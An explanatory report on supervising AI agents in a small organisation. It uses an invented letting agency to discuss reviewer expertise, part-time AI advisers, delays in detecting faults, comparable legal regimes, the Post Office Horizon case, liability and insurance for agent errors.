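A reviewer doesn't always need to understand software. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rated how well each user understood the task. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Users' occupations mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used a programming language but knows which rules the accounts must follow, and notices when a program mishandles the end of the month.

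This is good evidence that people who know their own business can direct an agent. It is weaker evidence that they catch the agent's mistakes, because Anthropic counted passed tests and the user's own approval as signs of success. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study handed in faulty code that had passed tests and that they had approved themselves. Claude also rated success from transcripts alone, and nobody checked whether the work was useful afterwards.

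There is some direct evidence that people can catch errors. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 75% of the faults in the billing task with the missing refunds, but only 8% in the hardest task. The billing fault may have been easier to find because anyone who has handled invoices knows that a refund should reduce the total. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent often chose a holiday itinerary that didn't match the request. When participants could check each step, the share of correct bookings rose from 6% to 23%. Most bookings were still wrong, even though participants only had to compare the itinerary with the request to spot the error.

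Two of the tasks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues set show that people's success with an agent depends heavily on whether a wrong result looks wrong. People using the agent to put a particular pizza in a shopping basket succeeded in eight of nine attempts. When they asked how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, only two of twelve answers were right. The agent often couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. A total based on an estimated price looks like any other total, so only half of the people who got such an estimate noticed.

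The office manager can check some things about a payment, such as whether a document is a quotation or an invoice, and he can ask a tenant whether her heating works. He would find it much harder to judge whether the agent has been choosing contractors fairly, because no single booking would look wrong. Ringing the tenants about the day's five largest repairs would take him half an hour and probably catch more problems than clicking quickly through 30 approvals. Green's doubts therefore seem justified for a general instruction to "review the output", but less so for a specific check that the reviewer already knows how to do.

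### Hospitals with and without the means to test

American hospitals show how an organisation's resources affect whether it tests AI at all. Many use predictive models, for example to estimate which patients are likely to get worse. A model that works well in one hospital may work badly in another with different patients, so a careful hospital tests the model on its own records.

A study in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive AI models, according to a University of Minnesota summary. Of those, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, and hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely to have done so. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that hospitals that had developed their own models tested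 them more often than those that used one from their records-software supplier.

The survey relied on hospitals' own reports and doesn't show whether testing improved care. Richer hospitals may also differ in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if testing needs staff that poorer hospitals don't have.

ASTP (2025), the US health department's technology policy office, reports wider use in a newer survey, with 71% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024. Most evaluated at least some models for accuracy and bias, but fewer evaluated all or most of them. Three-quarters said that several people or groups were accountable for the evaluation. This could mean that experts from different departments share the work, or that each assumes another has done it.

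Hospitals were also less likely to test models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The article suggests that hospitals may wrongly consider administrative uses low-risk. A letting agency could make the same mistake, because all its agent's work, including deciding that a leak can wait until Wednesday, looks administrative.

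### Lawyers who could have checked

Human review can also fail when the reviewer is qualified. AI systems sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers can check whether a case exists by looking it up in a legal database, but many still file documents that cite invented cases. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson) counts more than 1,000 such filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves. Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025) found a sevenfold increase during 2025 in cases where courts caught someone misusing generative AI.

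Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined which lawyers were responsible in 114 American cases up to October 2025. The cases involved 129 law firms and other legal offices, of which 50.4% were lawyers working alone and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers.

The 90% share doesn't prove that small firms are more careless. Small practices dominate the American legal profession, so they would account for most of the cases even if every firm made mistakes at the same rate. Pfefferkorn's figures don't measure how likely any one firm is to have the problem, because nobody knows how many lawyers in each group use AI, and a large firm may catch more invented cases before they reach a court.

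Her explanation is still useful to other small organisations. Many of the lawyers had not understood that AI tools could produce false results, so they saw no reason to check for them. Lawyers in small practices also have heavy caseloads and few colleagues to help. Both problems could affect an office manager, even one who can recognise a quotation.

The same database listed 160 cases in which people without a lawyer filed documents with such errors. These people had less legal knowledge to help them check the AI tool's output, and often had no affordable alternative to it.

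In Pfefferkorn's cases, the court or opposing lawyers found the errors. Opposing lawyers can do the same check as the person who filed the document, but they have a reason to hope it fails. No opponent checks the letting agency's payments. The nearest equivalent is a property owner who reads her monthly statement and asks why she has paid for a pump that isn't there.

### Who takes the blame

When an automated system fails, the nearest human can take the blame even if they barely controlled it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and of the people behind it.

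One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them. The office manager had a similar problem with "matched to job", which described what the agent had done, not the state of the heating in Flat 12.

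Passi and Singh apply Elish's idea to people who supervise AI agents, describing them as "better positioned to absorb blame than to prevent harm". This seems to fit the office manager, whose name is on the payment record. The integrator can truthfully tell the director that a person approved every payment, and the director can truthfully tell the property owner that a member of staff made a mistake. But the integrator wrote the approval screen and chose the word "matched". The director decided that one person would review 30 payments in 20 minutes, and discouraged him from rejecting any.

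He bears some of the blame. The attachment had "Quotation" printed at the top, and he could have opened it without knowing anything about software. If he had been sent only three payments to review that day, with clear instructions to open each document and the director's backing if he refused one, it would be fair to hold him responsible for the £960. Elish's idea is a reason to find out whether reviewers had a realistic chance of catching a mistake, but it doesn't excuse everyone who misses one.

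The director could test this by showing three colleagues the same screen for 40 seconds each. If they all approve the payment, the fault lies mainly in the process, and a new office manager would make the same mistake. If two of them open the attachment and object, the director has a better reason to talk to the office manager about his work.

The office manager probably won't have to repay the £960, since the agency owes the property owner the money and an explanation. He could still lose the director's trust or his job. Blaming only him would also hurt the agency, because nobody would then change the screen.

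Model providers' terms make customers responsible for checking what the AI produces, whether or not they are able to, so the agency can end up in the same position as its office manager. Passi and Singh would instead require the companies that build agents to make the agents' actions easy to inspect, and the organisations that use agents to give reviewers training, time and authority. They also want reviewers to have expertise in the work itself, which the office manager has. The fractional head of technology could have told him what "matched" meant, but visits only once every two weeks, and the agent asks for about 300 approvals in that time.

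## Oversight that is part-time or outsourced

An organisation that can't assess its own AI agent can hire someone outside to do it, usually for a few hours or days at a time. The invented letting agency has a fractional head of technology who comes only every two weeks and a managed service provider that looks after laptops and email. If the agent starts making mistakes, neither is likely to notice that week.

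### What the advisers sell

Fractional AI officers mostly sell the same work: deciding where to use AI, choosing suppliers, writing rules for staff and reporting to the owner or the board. They differ more in how much time they give. The Fractional AI Exec's *Pricing* starts with a monthly call and excludes building anything or meeting the client's staff. Lugo's *Fractional Chief AI Officer* describes one security engineer setting up and then managing a small firm's AI system. Kriv AI's *Fractional Chief AI Officer (vCAIO)* offers large companies in regulated industries someone to chair their AI committee and deal with regulators. Negodiuk AI's *Top 10 Fractional AI Officer Consultants (2026)* gives British prices for packages from a firm called Head of AI.

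| Provider | Intended customers | Time per month | Price per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fractional AI Exec | Companies of $1–10 million | One call of 60–90 minutes, plus messages | $1,500 |
| Lugo | Firms of 5–100 staff | Usually 10–20 hours | $3,000–$8,000 |
| Head of AI | UK and European companies | 4, 8 or 12 half-days | £4,000, £7,500 or £10,500 |
| Kriv AI | Revenue of $500 million to $5 billion | 2, 4 or 8 days | $8,000, $16,000 or $28,000 |

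Other sellers offer more time. Kuware's *Fractional Chief AI Officer* describes two days a week as typical, and Lilach Bullock's *Fractional AI Officer* puts British fees at £3,000 to £15,000 a month for one to three days a week. GoFractional's *Fractional Chief AI Officer Cost & Rates* reports an average rate of $210 an hour, but bases this on only four job advertisements and 350 candidates' profiles.

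These are sales materials, so they show what is on offer but provide little evidence of whether it works. Lugo, for example, claims that a small business gets 80% of a full-time officer's value for 20–30% of the cost, but doesn't explain how it measured that value. Head of AI's smallest package costs £48,000 a year for 48 half-days, and a letting agency could probably employ a full-time property manager for that amount instead.

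Lugo also writes of advisers with 5 to 10 clients. Ten clients at 20 hours each would take

10 × 20 = 200 hours a month

which is more than a full-time job. Five clients at the same rate would take 100 hours and leave some time for emergencies. A customer should therefore ask how many clients the adviser has, and what happens if several need help at once. This is likely when their agents run on the same AI model, because one bad update could affect them all on the same morning. Managed service providers had a similar problem in July 2021, when criminals attacked Kaseya, whose software many of them used to manage their clients' computers. The attack reached up to 1,500 businesses over one weekend.

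A managed service provider usually charges a fixed monthly fee for each user or device. It installs updates, makes backups, answers staff's questions and watches for suspicious logins, often around the clock. But this kind of monitoring can miss an agent that pays the wrong plumber, because the agent is online and has logged in correctly. The letting agency would have to add the agent to the contract and explain what a bad payment looks like before the provider could watch for one.

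### Whether the adviser answers for results

Some sellers promise accountability as well as advice. Innovation Vista's *Virtual Chief AI Officer (vCAIO) Services* offers an executive with "decision rights" who takes responsibility for whether AI investments pay off. TechCXO's *Fractional Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer (CAIO)* promises an "accountable" officer, and Alex Goryachev's *Fractional Chief AI Officer* says he stays accountable for the client's direction between engagements.

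These officers can be accountable without being liable. The most obvious consequence they face is losing the client, which is a real threat to an adviser who works month to month, like Innovation Vista's. But none of these three sellers promises to cover losses caused by an AI agent. If the letting agency's AI agent sent £10,000 to the wrong account, the director could dismiss the fractional head of technology, but that would not recover the money.

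Kriv AI is the most explicit about what it leaves to the customer. It doesn't act as a fiduciary, someone legally required to put the customer's interests first. It also won't sign statements to regulators for the customer or guarantee how a regulator will respond. These limits are reasonable for someone who works two days a month and can't control what happens on the other days. But a director who reads only the title "chief AI officer" might think that someone has taken full responsibility for the organisation's AI.

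*AI Leadership, Without the Full-Time Hire* similarly leaves daily execution to the customer's own team, which at the letting agency would be the bookkeeper and the office manager. A signed contract could cover more or less than an advertisement, so the director should check what is agreed for the days between visits.

### How long a fault lasts between visits

Suppose an update makes the example agency's AI agent book the wrong kind of contractor four times a day. The bookings look normal, so nobody in the office notices. The part-time head of technology reads a sample of the agent's log every 14 days.

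The fault could have started on any day between two visits, so the next visit is on average half an interval, or seven days, away. If the adviser is certain to spot the fault then, it causes an average of 7 × 4 = 28 wrong bookings.

Now suppose the adviser has only a 50% chance of spotting it at each visit. This is like tossing a coin until it lands on heads, which takes two tosses on average. If the chance of success is p, it takes 1/p visits on average. The first visit comes after half an interval, and each later one comes a full interval after the one before. With T days between visits, the average delay is therefore

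T/2 + T × (1/p − 1) = T × (1/p − 1/2)

With T = 14 and p = 0.5, the fault lasts 14 × 1.5 = 21 days and causes 84 wrong bookings. Halving the adviser's chance of spotting the fault makes it last three times as long.

The agent also keeps running until someone stops it, and the adviser might have to email the director, who then asks the integrator to act. The Fractional AI Exec replies to messages within 24 to 48 hours on weekdays, so a question sent on a Friday evening could wait until Tuesday. The table uses an assumed delay of three days between finding the fault and stopping the agent.

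| Checks | Chance of spotting the fault each time | Average days until found | Wrong bookings by then | Wrong bookings by the time it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 14 days | 100% | 7 | 28 | 40 |
| Every 14 days | 50% | 21 | 84 | 96 |
| Daily | 100% | 0.5 | 2 | 14 |
| Daily | 50% | 1.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Daily | 20% | 4.5 | 18 | 30 |

A bookkeeper who checks every day, with only a 20% chance of noticing the fault each time, would find it sooner on average than an expert who always notices it but comes every two weeks. A chance of about 13% would be enough to match the expert. With daily checks, most of the damage can come from the time it takes to stop the agent. If the bookkeeper could switch the agent off herself, the 14 wrong bookings in the third row would fall to about two.

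The formula assumes that each check is a fresh chance to spot the fault, which is often untrue. If the bookkeeper doesn't know that a gas boiler needs a specially registered engineer, she will miss a wrong booking on the fiftieth day just as she did on the first. Likewise, an expert with a 50% chance of spotting a fault overall might always spot half of all faults and never spot the other half. The faults they can't spot would last until somebody else noticed them, however often the expert came.

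An average also makes the delays look more regular than they are. With fortnightly visits and an independent 50% chance of catching a fault at each one, one fault in eight would go undetected through three visits, and would be between four and six weeks old by the third.

### What automatic alerts change

An alert checks every action as it happens, so it catches the faults it covers almost immediately. A rule that flagged two payments of the same amount to one contractor within a month would have caught the duplicate £480 payment within seconds. But if the alert only sent an email at two o'clock on Sunday morning, the money would still have gone. The alert is much more useful if the software also holds the payment until somebody has looked at it.

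Alerts can't find faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. Suppose they caught 60% of the invented agency's faults at once and left the rest to the fortnightly adviser with a 50% chance. The average delay would fall from 21 days to

0.4 × 21 = 8.4 days

but each of the remaining faults would still last 21 days on average. The director might also become less watchful because the agent seemed to be under control.

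False alarms limit how many rules are useful. A plumber who charges a standard £90 call-out fee will often be due the same amount twice in a week, for two different flats. If the rule flags ten legitimate payments for every duplicate, the office manager will probably start approving flagged payments by habit. Comparing the address and the job as well would remove most of these false alarms. Someone has to think of that refinement, and the adviser could use one of their afternoons to do so.

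### Laws that allow an outside officer

Several laws let an organisation appoint an outsider to a required expert role. The three below also specify what the organisation can't delegate, though none is about AI agents.

| Rule | Role | What stays with the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| US Safeguards Rule (16 CFR 314.4) | "Qualified Individual" who runs information security | Responsibility for compliance, and a senior member of staff who directs and oversees the outsider |
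| New York's cybersecurity rule (23 NYCRR 500.4) | Chief information security officer | The same, plus oversight by a board that understands the subject well enough |
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Articles 37–39) | Data protection officer | Responsibility for compliance, and all decisions about why and how to use personal data |

The Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses outside banking, such as mortgage brokers and tax preparers. If a firm hires an outside expert to run its security programme, a senior employee must supervise the expert, and the outside provider must maintain a security programme that protects the firm. The FTC tells these firms in its guidance that "the buck still stops with you". The supervisor doesn't have to be an expert, which makes the rule workable for a small firm but means the supervisor may not know whether the expert is doing a good job.

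New York's rules partly address this. The board, or whoever governs the firm, must understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, though it may use advisers for this. The firm's most senior executive and its security officer must both sign its annual compliance statement, so an adviser that refuses to sign statements to regulators, as Kriv AI does, couldn't fully perform the security officer's role. But the smallest firms, including those with fewer than 20 employees and contractors, don't have to appoint a security officer. The Safeguards Rule also exempts firms that hold data on fewer than 5,000 consumers from some requirements, such as the annual written report to the board.

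A European data protection officer advises the organisation and monitors whether it complies, whereas the American officers run a security programme under the firm's direction. The organisation must not tell the data protection officer how to do this work or punish them for doing it, and the officer must be able to report to its top management. Data protection officers can work part-time, serve several organisations or be outside contractors, but their legal tasks stay the same and they must have the time and resources to do them.

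For an organisation that uses an AI agent, the American model is better at getting things done because it gives the person in the oversight role authority, while the European model is better at getting an honest opinion because it gives that person legal protection. The letting agency's fractional head of technology has neither, so the director can ignore the head's advice or cancel the next visit.

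### What data protection officers report

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has studied how well the European model works. Its *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) combines findings from 25 authorities, with 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from data protection officers.

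In the typical country, 46% of the officers worked full-time, and 34% served more than one organisation. When the survey asked how much of a full-time officer's hours went to data protection, only 22% of the officers who answered said more than nine-tenths, and 17% said a tenth or less. Several authorities worried that outside officers took on too many clients to give each enough time. Others pointed out that many officers had no deputy, so the work could stop when they were ill or resigned.

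Most respondents thought the officer had enough resources, but this was less common in the public sector. Resources were sufficient in 91% of cases where authorities had questioned only private organisations, compared with 66% where they had questioned only public ones. The survey didn't record the size of the organisations, so it can't show whether small firms had more trouble.

The officers were less positive than the organisations about how things worked in practice.

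| Answer | Organisations | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is consulted on data protection every time | 27.9% | 20.8% |
| The officer always has enough information | 54.7% | 39.5% |
| The organisation follows the officer's opinions "very well" | 60.7% | 47.3% |

The gaps may partly reflect the fact that the two groups came largely from different countries and organisations. Organisations also have a reason to describe themselves favourably to their regulator, as the EDPB acknowledges. Even by the organisations' own account, almost half of officers sometimes lacked information they needed.

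About 45% of respondents expected the data protection officer to report to top management only once or twice a year, and 17% expected no such reports. One or two reports a year might be enough for a filing system that seldom changes, but an agent that pays contractors every night can do a lot of damage in six months. An adviser on AI agents would probably also find it harder to get information, because they lack a data protection officer's legal right to be involved.

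The EDPB recommends that organisations check how many clients an outside officer has. A letting agency could do the same for its fractional head of technology. It could also record its reasons for rejecting advice, which only about a third of the survey's respondents said they always did.

### The Post Office and its supplier

Part-time help is most useful when the adviser can find things out without relying on the supplier. The British Post Office depended on Fujitsu, which built and ran its Horizon accounting system, and the case shows the harm this can cause. From 1999 Horizon, which was ordinary software rather than AI, recorded sales and cash in branches run by self-employed subpostmasters, who had to make up any shortfall it showed. Software faults caused some of the shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and many others lost their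 savings or businesses.

Pamela Stubbs, a subpostmaster, repeatedly reported unexplained shortfalls, and the Post Office promised a full investigation. In *Post Office Group Litigation*, a 2019 judgment, Mr Justice Fraser found that this investigation seemed to have consisted only of the system's supplier, Fujitsu, asserting that there was "nothing wrong with the kit". The Post Office had accepted Fujitsu's assurance about its own product.

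Hiring an expert didn't solve this problem. In a second judgment that year, published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026), Fraser examined the work of Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness. Worden had calculated that software faults were extremely unlikely to have affected the subpostmasters' accounts, because the known faults had hit very few of the over three million sets of monthly accounts. But the calculation assumed that Fujitsu had found every case. One fault, which could record the same delivery of cash several times, went undiscovered for five years.

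Worden also relied on Fujitsu's account of whether its staff could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, said that they could. Worden wrote that he had "established" that Roll was wrong. Fujitsu's witnesses then corrected their statements and accepted that such access was possible, but Worden didn't change his opinion. Fraser found that Worden had taken a partisan view of the evidence. An adviser who judges the letting agency's agent only from the integrator's summaries could make a similar mistake without being biased, because the summaries would contain only what the integrator had noticed.

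Worden treated people's review of the figures as one of Horizon's safeguards. Fraser replied that some of these safeguards were manual checks, not part of the system. They also depended on the subpostmasters knowing what to look for, and neither company generally told them about known faults. Similarly, the bookkeeper who found the second £480 payment is not a safety feature of the agent, and the integrator shouldn't get credit for her work.

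In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the Post Office said it deeply regretted its "reliance on Fujitsu" and its belief that Horizon was reliable. It said that some people in important senior roles had too little experience of the technology, and that junior staff hadn't felt able to report problems upwards. It also blamed a mindset that put the company's reputation and commercial interests first.

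Dependence on a supplier is therefore only part of the explanation, because more expertise would have made little difference to managers who didn't want to hear about problems with Horizon. The first volume of the inquiry's final report, which Jones (2025) quotes in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*, found that a number of Post Office employees, some senior, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors. The company had also hired independent investigators, Second Sight, whose 2013 interim report raised concerns. By its own account, the Post Office responded defensively and refused to consider that Horizon might be at fault.

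The inquiry has not yet published its full account of these decisions. Williams (2026) wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, that he was some months from finishing the remaining five volumes, which he will publish together.

The Post Office told the inquiry that it now monitors Fujitsu's performance more closely and tells branches about newly identified defects within 48 hours. It also has to prove that a shortfall is a genuine loss and the subpostmaster's fault before holding them responsible. That last change would help even an organisation that doesn't understand its software, because the organisation would stop treating the software's records as proof against people who dispute them. If the letting agency's agent reports that a tenant hasn't paid, the agency can check the bank statement before it writes to her.

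### Advisers with something else to sell

An outside adviser may have reasons to go easy on an agent or its supplier, most plainly when the adviser built the system. Lugo presents building and managing as one service and argues that continuity is valuable. Someone who built the agent knows where to look for faults, so may be more likely to spot one at each visit. But they also have to tell the customer when the fault is their own, and they may miss during a check what they missed while building the agent.

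Other conflicts come from an adviser's relationships with suppliers. Innovation Vista says that it has no reseller relationships and sells no software or implementation work. Kriv AI offers to oversee the risks of using suppliers including Anthropic and Amazon, and discloses that it belongs to both companies' partner programmes. A customer could reasonably ask what Kriv AI earns from these partnerships, though membership doesn't show that its advice is biased. An adviser with no such ties still has an interest in keeping the client, so it may hesitate to say that the client doesn't need an agent or a monthly adviser.

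Data protection law has a useful test for conflicts of interest. In *X-Fab Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a data protection officer may have a conflict if another of their roles involves deciding why or how the organisation uses personal data. They would then have to review their own decisions. The European Data Protection Board found similar problems among outside officers. Some law firms acted as a client's data protection officer and also represented it in data protection court cases. One officer served both a customer and the supplier that the customer was supposed to monitor.

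The letting agency could also ask whether its fractional head of technology is reviewing something they chose, built or profit from. If the head had recommended the integrator in return for 10% of its fees, the director would need someone else to judge whether the integrator's duplicate check was good enough. A firm of 20 people can't always avoid such conflicts, since the adviser who knows the agent best may have built it, but the firm can at least find out about them before relying on the advice.

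### When the advice is wrong

Like the integrator, an adviser normally owes only reasonable skill and care, so a wrong answer isn't always a breach. The letting agency would probably have no claim if its adviser tested the AI agent as a competent adviser would and missed an unusual fault, but it might have one if the adviser called the agent safe after reading only the integrator's brochure.

In England the agency would also have to show that its loss was the kind the adviser was supposed to protect it from. The House of Lords illustrated this in the *SAAMCO* case (1996) with a climber whose doctor carelessly tells him that his knee is fit. He goes on an expedition he would otherwise have avoided, and gets hurt in a way that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor isn't liable for the injury, because the advice was only about the knee.

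Suppose the director had asked the adviser whether the agent stored tenants' passports safely, and the adviser had carelessly said yes. If the agent then paid a plumber twice, the adviser wouldn't have to cover the loss, even if better advice about the passports would have led the agency to cancel the project. The adviser could be liable if the director had instead asked whether it was safe to let the agent pay bills under £500. The agency's claim could therefore depend on a short email recording what the director asked.

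Contributory negligence can also reduce a claim against an adviser. In *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021), auditors had wrongly told a building society that it could use a particular accounting method for its interest-rate contracts. When the error came to light, the society had to end the contracts early and lost more than £32 million. The Supreme Court held the auditors liable because the society had wanted their advice on whether it could use the method. But the society recovered only half because it had used the contracts imprudently. The letting agency could face a similar reduction if it ignored weeks of complaints because an adviser had once approved the agent.

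An outside adviser's contract will often cap what the agency can recover, as the integrator's does. Even so, the agency may recover more from an adviser than from an employee, because employers rarely recover their losses from staff who make honest mistakes.

Advisers who take decisions can acquire further duties. English company law can treat someone who acts as a director as a director, whatever their title. A fractional officer who only makes recommendations is unlikely to be treated this way. The risk is higher for one who sits with the board and decides what the company will do, and a "not a fiduciary" clause in their contract wouldn't necessarily remove it.

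### When the adviser or integrator leaves

Either side can easily end a fractional arrangement. Innovation Vista works month to month, Goryachev asks for 30 days' notice after the first three months, and Kriv AI asks for 90 days after the first year. Goryachev writes that most engagements last 6 to 12 months and should end with a permanent owner inside the company. This makes sense for a company that can hire one, but in a firm of 20 people the role may fall to the office manager.

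The agent keeps running after its adviser leaves. If nobody replaces the letting agency's fractional head of technology, expert checks stop, and a fault that only an expert would notice could last indefinitely. Alerts may keep going to an email address that nobody reads. The reasons for the agent's settings can also be lost. A new director might raise a £500 payment limit to £2,000 to save time, without knowing that the old limit was there because the duplicate check was unreliable.

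If the agency loses its integrator, the effect depends on who holds the account with the model provider. If the integrator holds it and stops paying the bill, the agent could stop overnight, perhaps when 40 tenants have no hot water. That would be disruptive but obvious. If the agency holds the account, the agent may keep running normally with nobody able to repair it. When the provider later withdraws the model or changes how it behaves, the agency will have to find someone to work on code they have never seen.

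That person may also need permission to use the code. In the UK, a freelancer normally keeps the copyright in software written for a customer unless they have agreed in writing to transfer it. The customer will usually have at least an implied right to keep using the software, but it may be unclear whether another integrator can change or rebuild it. The law is clearer about tenants' information. Under data protection law, the contract must require the integrator to return or delete it at the end of the service, whichever the agency chooses.

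A two-person integrator can become unavailable without going out of business, for example if one owner falls ill while the other is on holiday. The agency can find out how serious this would be by asking a different developer to spend a morning with the code and the instructions. If that developer can't work out how to switch off payments while leaving the repairs bookings running, the agency depends on the integrator's two owners.

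Some organisations have the opposite problem and can't leave a supplier. Years after the 2019 judgments, Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal* reported that the Post Office was still using Horizon and had made huge mistakes in its rushed attempts to replace it. In December 2024 the Post Office was discussing an extension of Fujitsu's contract. A letting agency with 20 staff has far less to replace, and could go back to booking repairs by telephone if someone there still knows how to do it.

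### Part-time expertise or none

Nobody seems to have compared small firms that have a part-time AI adviser with similar firms that have none. The argument for a part-time adviser therefore rests mainly on what an expert can do in a short time, and it is stronger for setting up an agent than for monitoring it.

An expert could have tested the letting agency's duplicate check in a few minutes, before the agent paid any bills. Once corrected, the check would have worked every night, including when the expert was away. Unlike the director, an expert would also have known to ask for the log.

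An adviser can also improve other people's checks. Suppose the bookkeeper has a 20% chance of spotting a fault each day, so that faults last 4.5 days on average. The adviser spends an hour showing her that quotations, renumbered invoices and new bank details deserve a second look. If this raises her chance to 50%, the average falls to 1.5 days. With four faulty actions a day, the training would prevent an average of 12 faulty actions per fault. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how an adviser may do more good by training the bookkeeper than by reading the log in her place.

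Getting advice can also help the agency in court. In *Haseldine v. Daw*, the landlord with the faulty lift avoided liability because he had hired competent engineers. An agency that consulted a competent adviser about its agent and followed the advice could more easily show that it had taken care.

The main argument against a part-time expert is that everyone else may become less careful. A director who wants to believe that the problem is being handled can mistake two visits a month for supervision. If the bookkeeper stopped her daily checks because an expert now came every two weeks, faults that used to last four and a half days could last three weeks.

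## Insurance, and organisations too small to pay

Even a careful organisation with a good adviser can face a loss larger than everything it owns. If it can't pay, the injured person goes without compensation. The organisation also has less reason to prevent the harm, because most of the loss would fall on somebody else. Insurance can help with both problems if insurers will cover AI agents, but in 2026 many American insurers prepared to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

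### The judgment-proof problem

A person or company is judgment-proof if they have too little money to pay what a court orders. The economist Steven Shavell analysed how this affects safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). For society, the best amount of care is the one that gives the lowest total of the cost of care and the expected harm. If a firm spends x on care, the chance of harm is p(x) and the loss is L, that total is

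x + p(x) × L

The Hand formula applies the same reasoning to one precaution at a time. But a firm whose assets A are smaller than L can lose only A, so its own total is

x + p(x) × A

Suppose the invented Dublin letting agency has assets of €200,000, and its AI agent could cause a €2 million loss by misjudging a gas leak. A safeguard costing €5,000 a year would cut the yearly chance of such a loss from 1% to 0.5%.

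| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | 1% × €2,000,000 = €20,000 | €5,000 + 0.5% × €2,000,000 = €15,000 |
| Expected cost to the agency | 1% × €200,000 = €2,000 | €5,000 + 0.5% × €200,000 = €6,000 |

The safeguard prevents €10,000 of expected harm, twice what it costs, but saves the agency only €1,000. An agency that considered only its own finances would skip it. The agency would need more than €1 million in assets before the safeguard paid for itself.

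This assumes strict liability, under which the agency is liable however careful it has been. Under fault-based liability, it would be liable only if it had been careless. If the safeguard counted as enough care, buying it would then remove the whole €2,000 of expected liability. The agency would still not buy it, but a firm with more than €500,000 now would. Fault-based liability can therefore lead some smaller firms to take care when strict liability would not.

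This problem mostly does not arise with cheap precautions. If an automatic alert for messages about gas cut the risk by the same amount for €400 a year, even the agency with €200,000 in assets would gain by having one. The director could also lose her livelihood and her reputation in the town as well as the company's assets, and she may simply not want to hurt anyone. The two-person integrator is a harder case, because it may own little more than two laptops and could start again under another name.

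A supplier that can pay may also take too little care if others bear part of the harm. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) find this in a theoretical model of agents that operate their users' online accounts. When some of the risk falls on the platform or third parties, the provider gains only part of the benefit of making the agent safer, so it invests too little in safety.

Insurance can restore the incentive. Full cover for the €2 million loss would cost at least €20,000 a year without the safeguard and €10,000 with it, so an insured agency would spend €5,000 on the safeguard to halve its premium. This works only if the insurer checks that the safeguard exists. If it charges everyone the same, the safeguard saves the agency nothing, and the agency has even less reason to buy it than it would without insurance.

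The agency may not want full cover anyway. The €20,000 premium is ten times the agency's own expected loss of €2,000, because most of the cover would protect other people. A small firm can therefore have a sound financial reason to buy too little insurance, even if it understands the risk perfectly.

### Which existing policies might pay

Small firms usually hold several policies, each for a different kind of loss. The table is a guide to how the common types might apply to the invented agency's mishaps, but actual cover depends on each policy's wording.

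| What the agent does | Policy to try first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Tells a tenant to keep using a leaking bath, and the ceiling below collapses | General liability, for injury and damage to others | An AI exclusion |
| Wrongly tells a landlord that a former tenant always paid on time | Professional liability, for mistakes in the firm's services | Whether unchecked AI output counts as the firm's service |
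| Sends a plumber a tenant's passport | Cyber, for data breaches and attacks | Whether the policy requires an intruder |
| Sends €400,000 to a fraudster | Crime, for theft and fraud | Whether the fraudster has to deceive a person, and a low limit for this kind of fraud |
| Pays £480 to a plumber twice | Possibly none | No injury, attack or theft, and a loss smaller than most excesses |
| Loses so much money that creditors sue the directors | Directors' liability | It protects the directors and doesn't replace the firm's money |

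The insurer Chubb takes a similar view in a guide for risk managers. It still treats a chatbot's leak of personal information as a cyber incident, and says advice the chatbot invents may still be a professional liability loss. The law firm Jones Day (2026) adds that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI system fails, and that directors' insurance may cover claims that a company exaggerated what its AI could do.

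Cyber insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Rooprai and Saini (2026), in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, explain that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as unauthorised access or an attack on a server. When the letting agency's agent paid the plumber twice, it had logged in properly and used a permission the agency had given it. Insurers including QBE and Beazley are now reviewing their policy wording.

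Whether an insurer pays a claim can also depend on a single definition. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes advice to security chiefs to check how their policies define a "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, the policy may not cover what an agent does.

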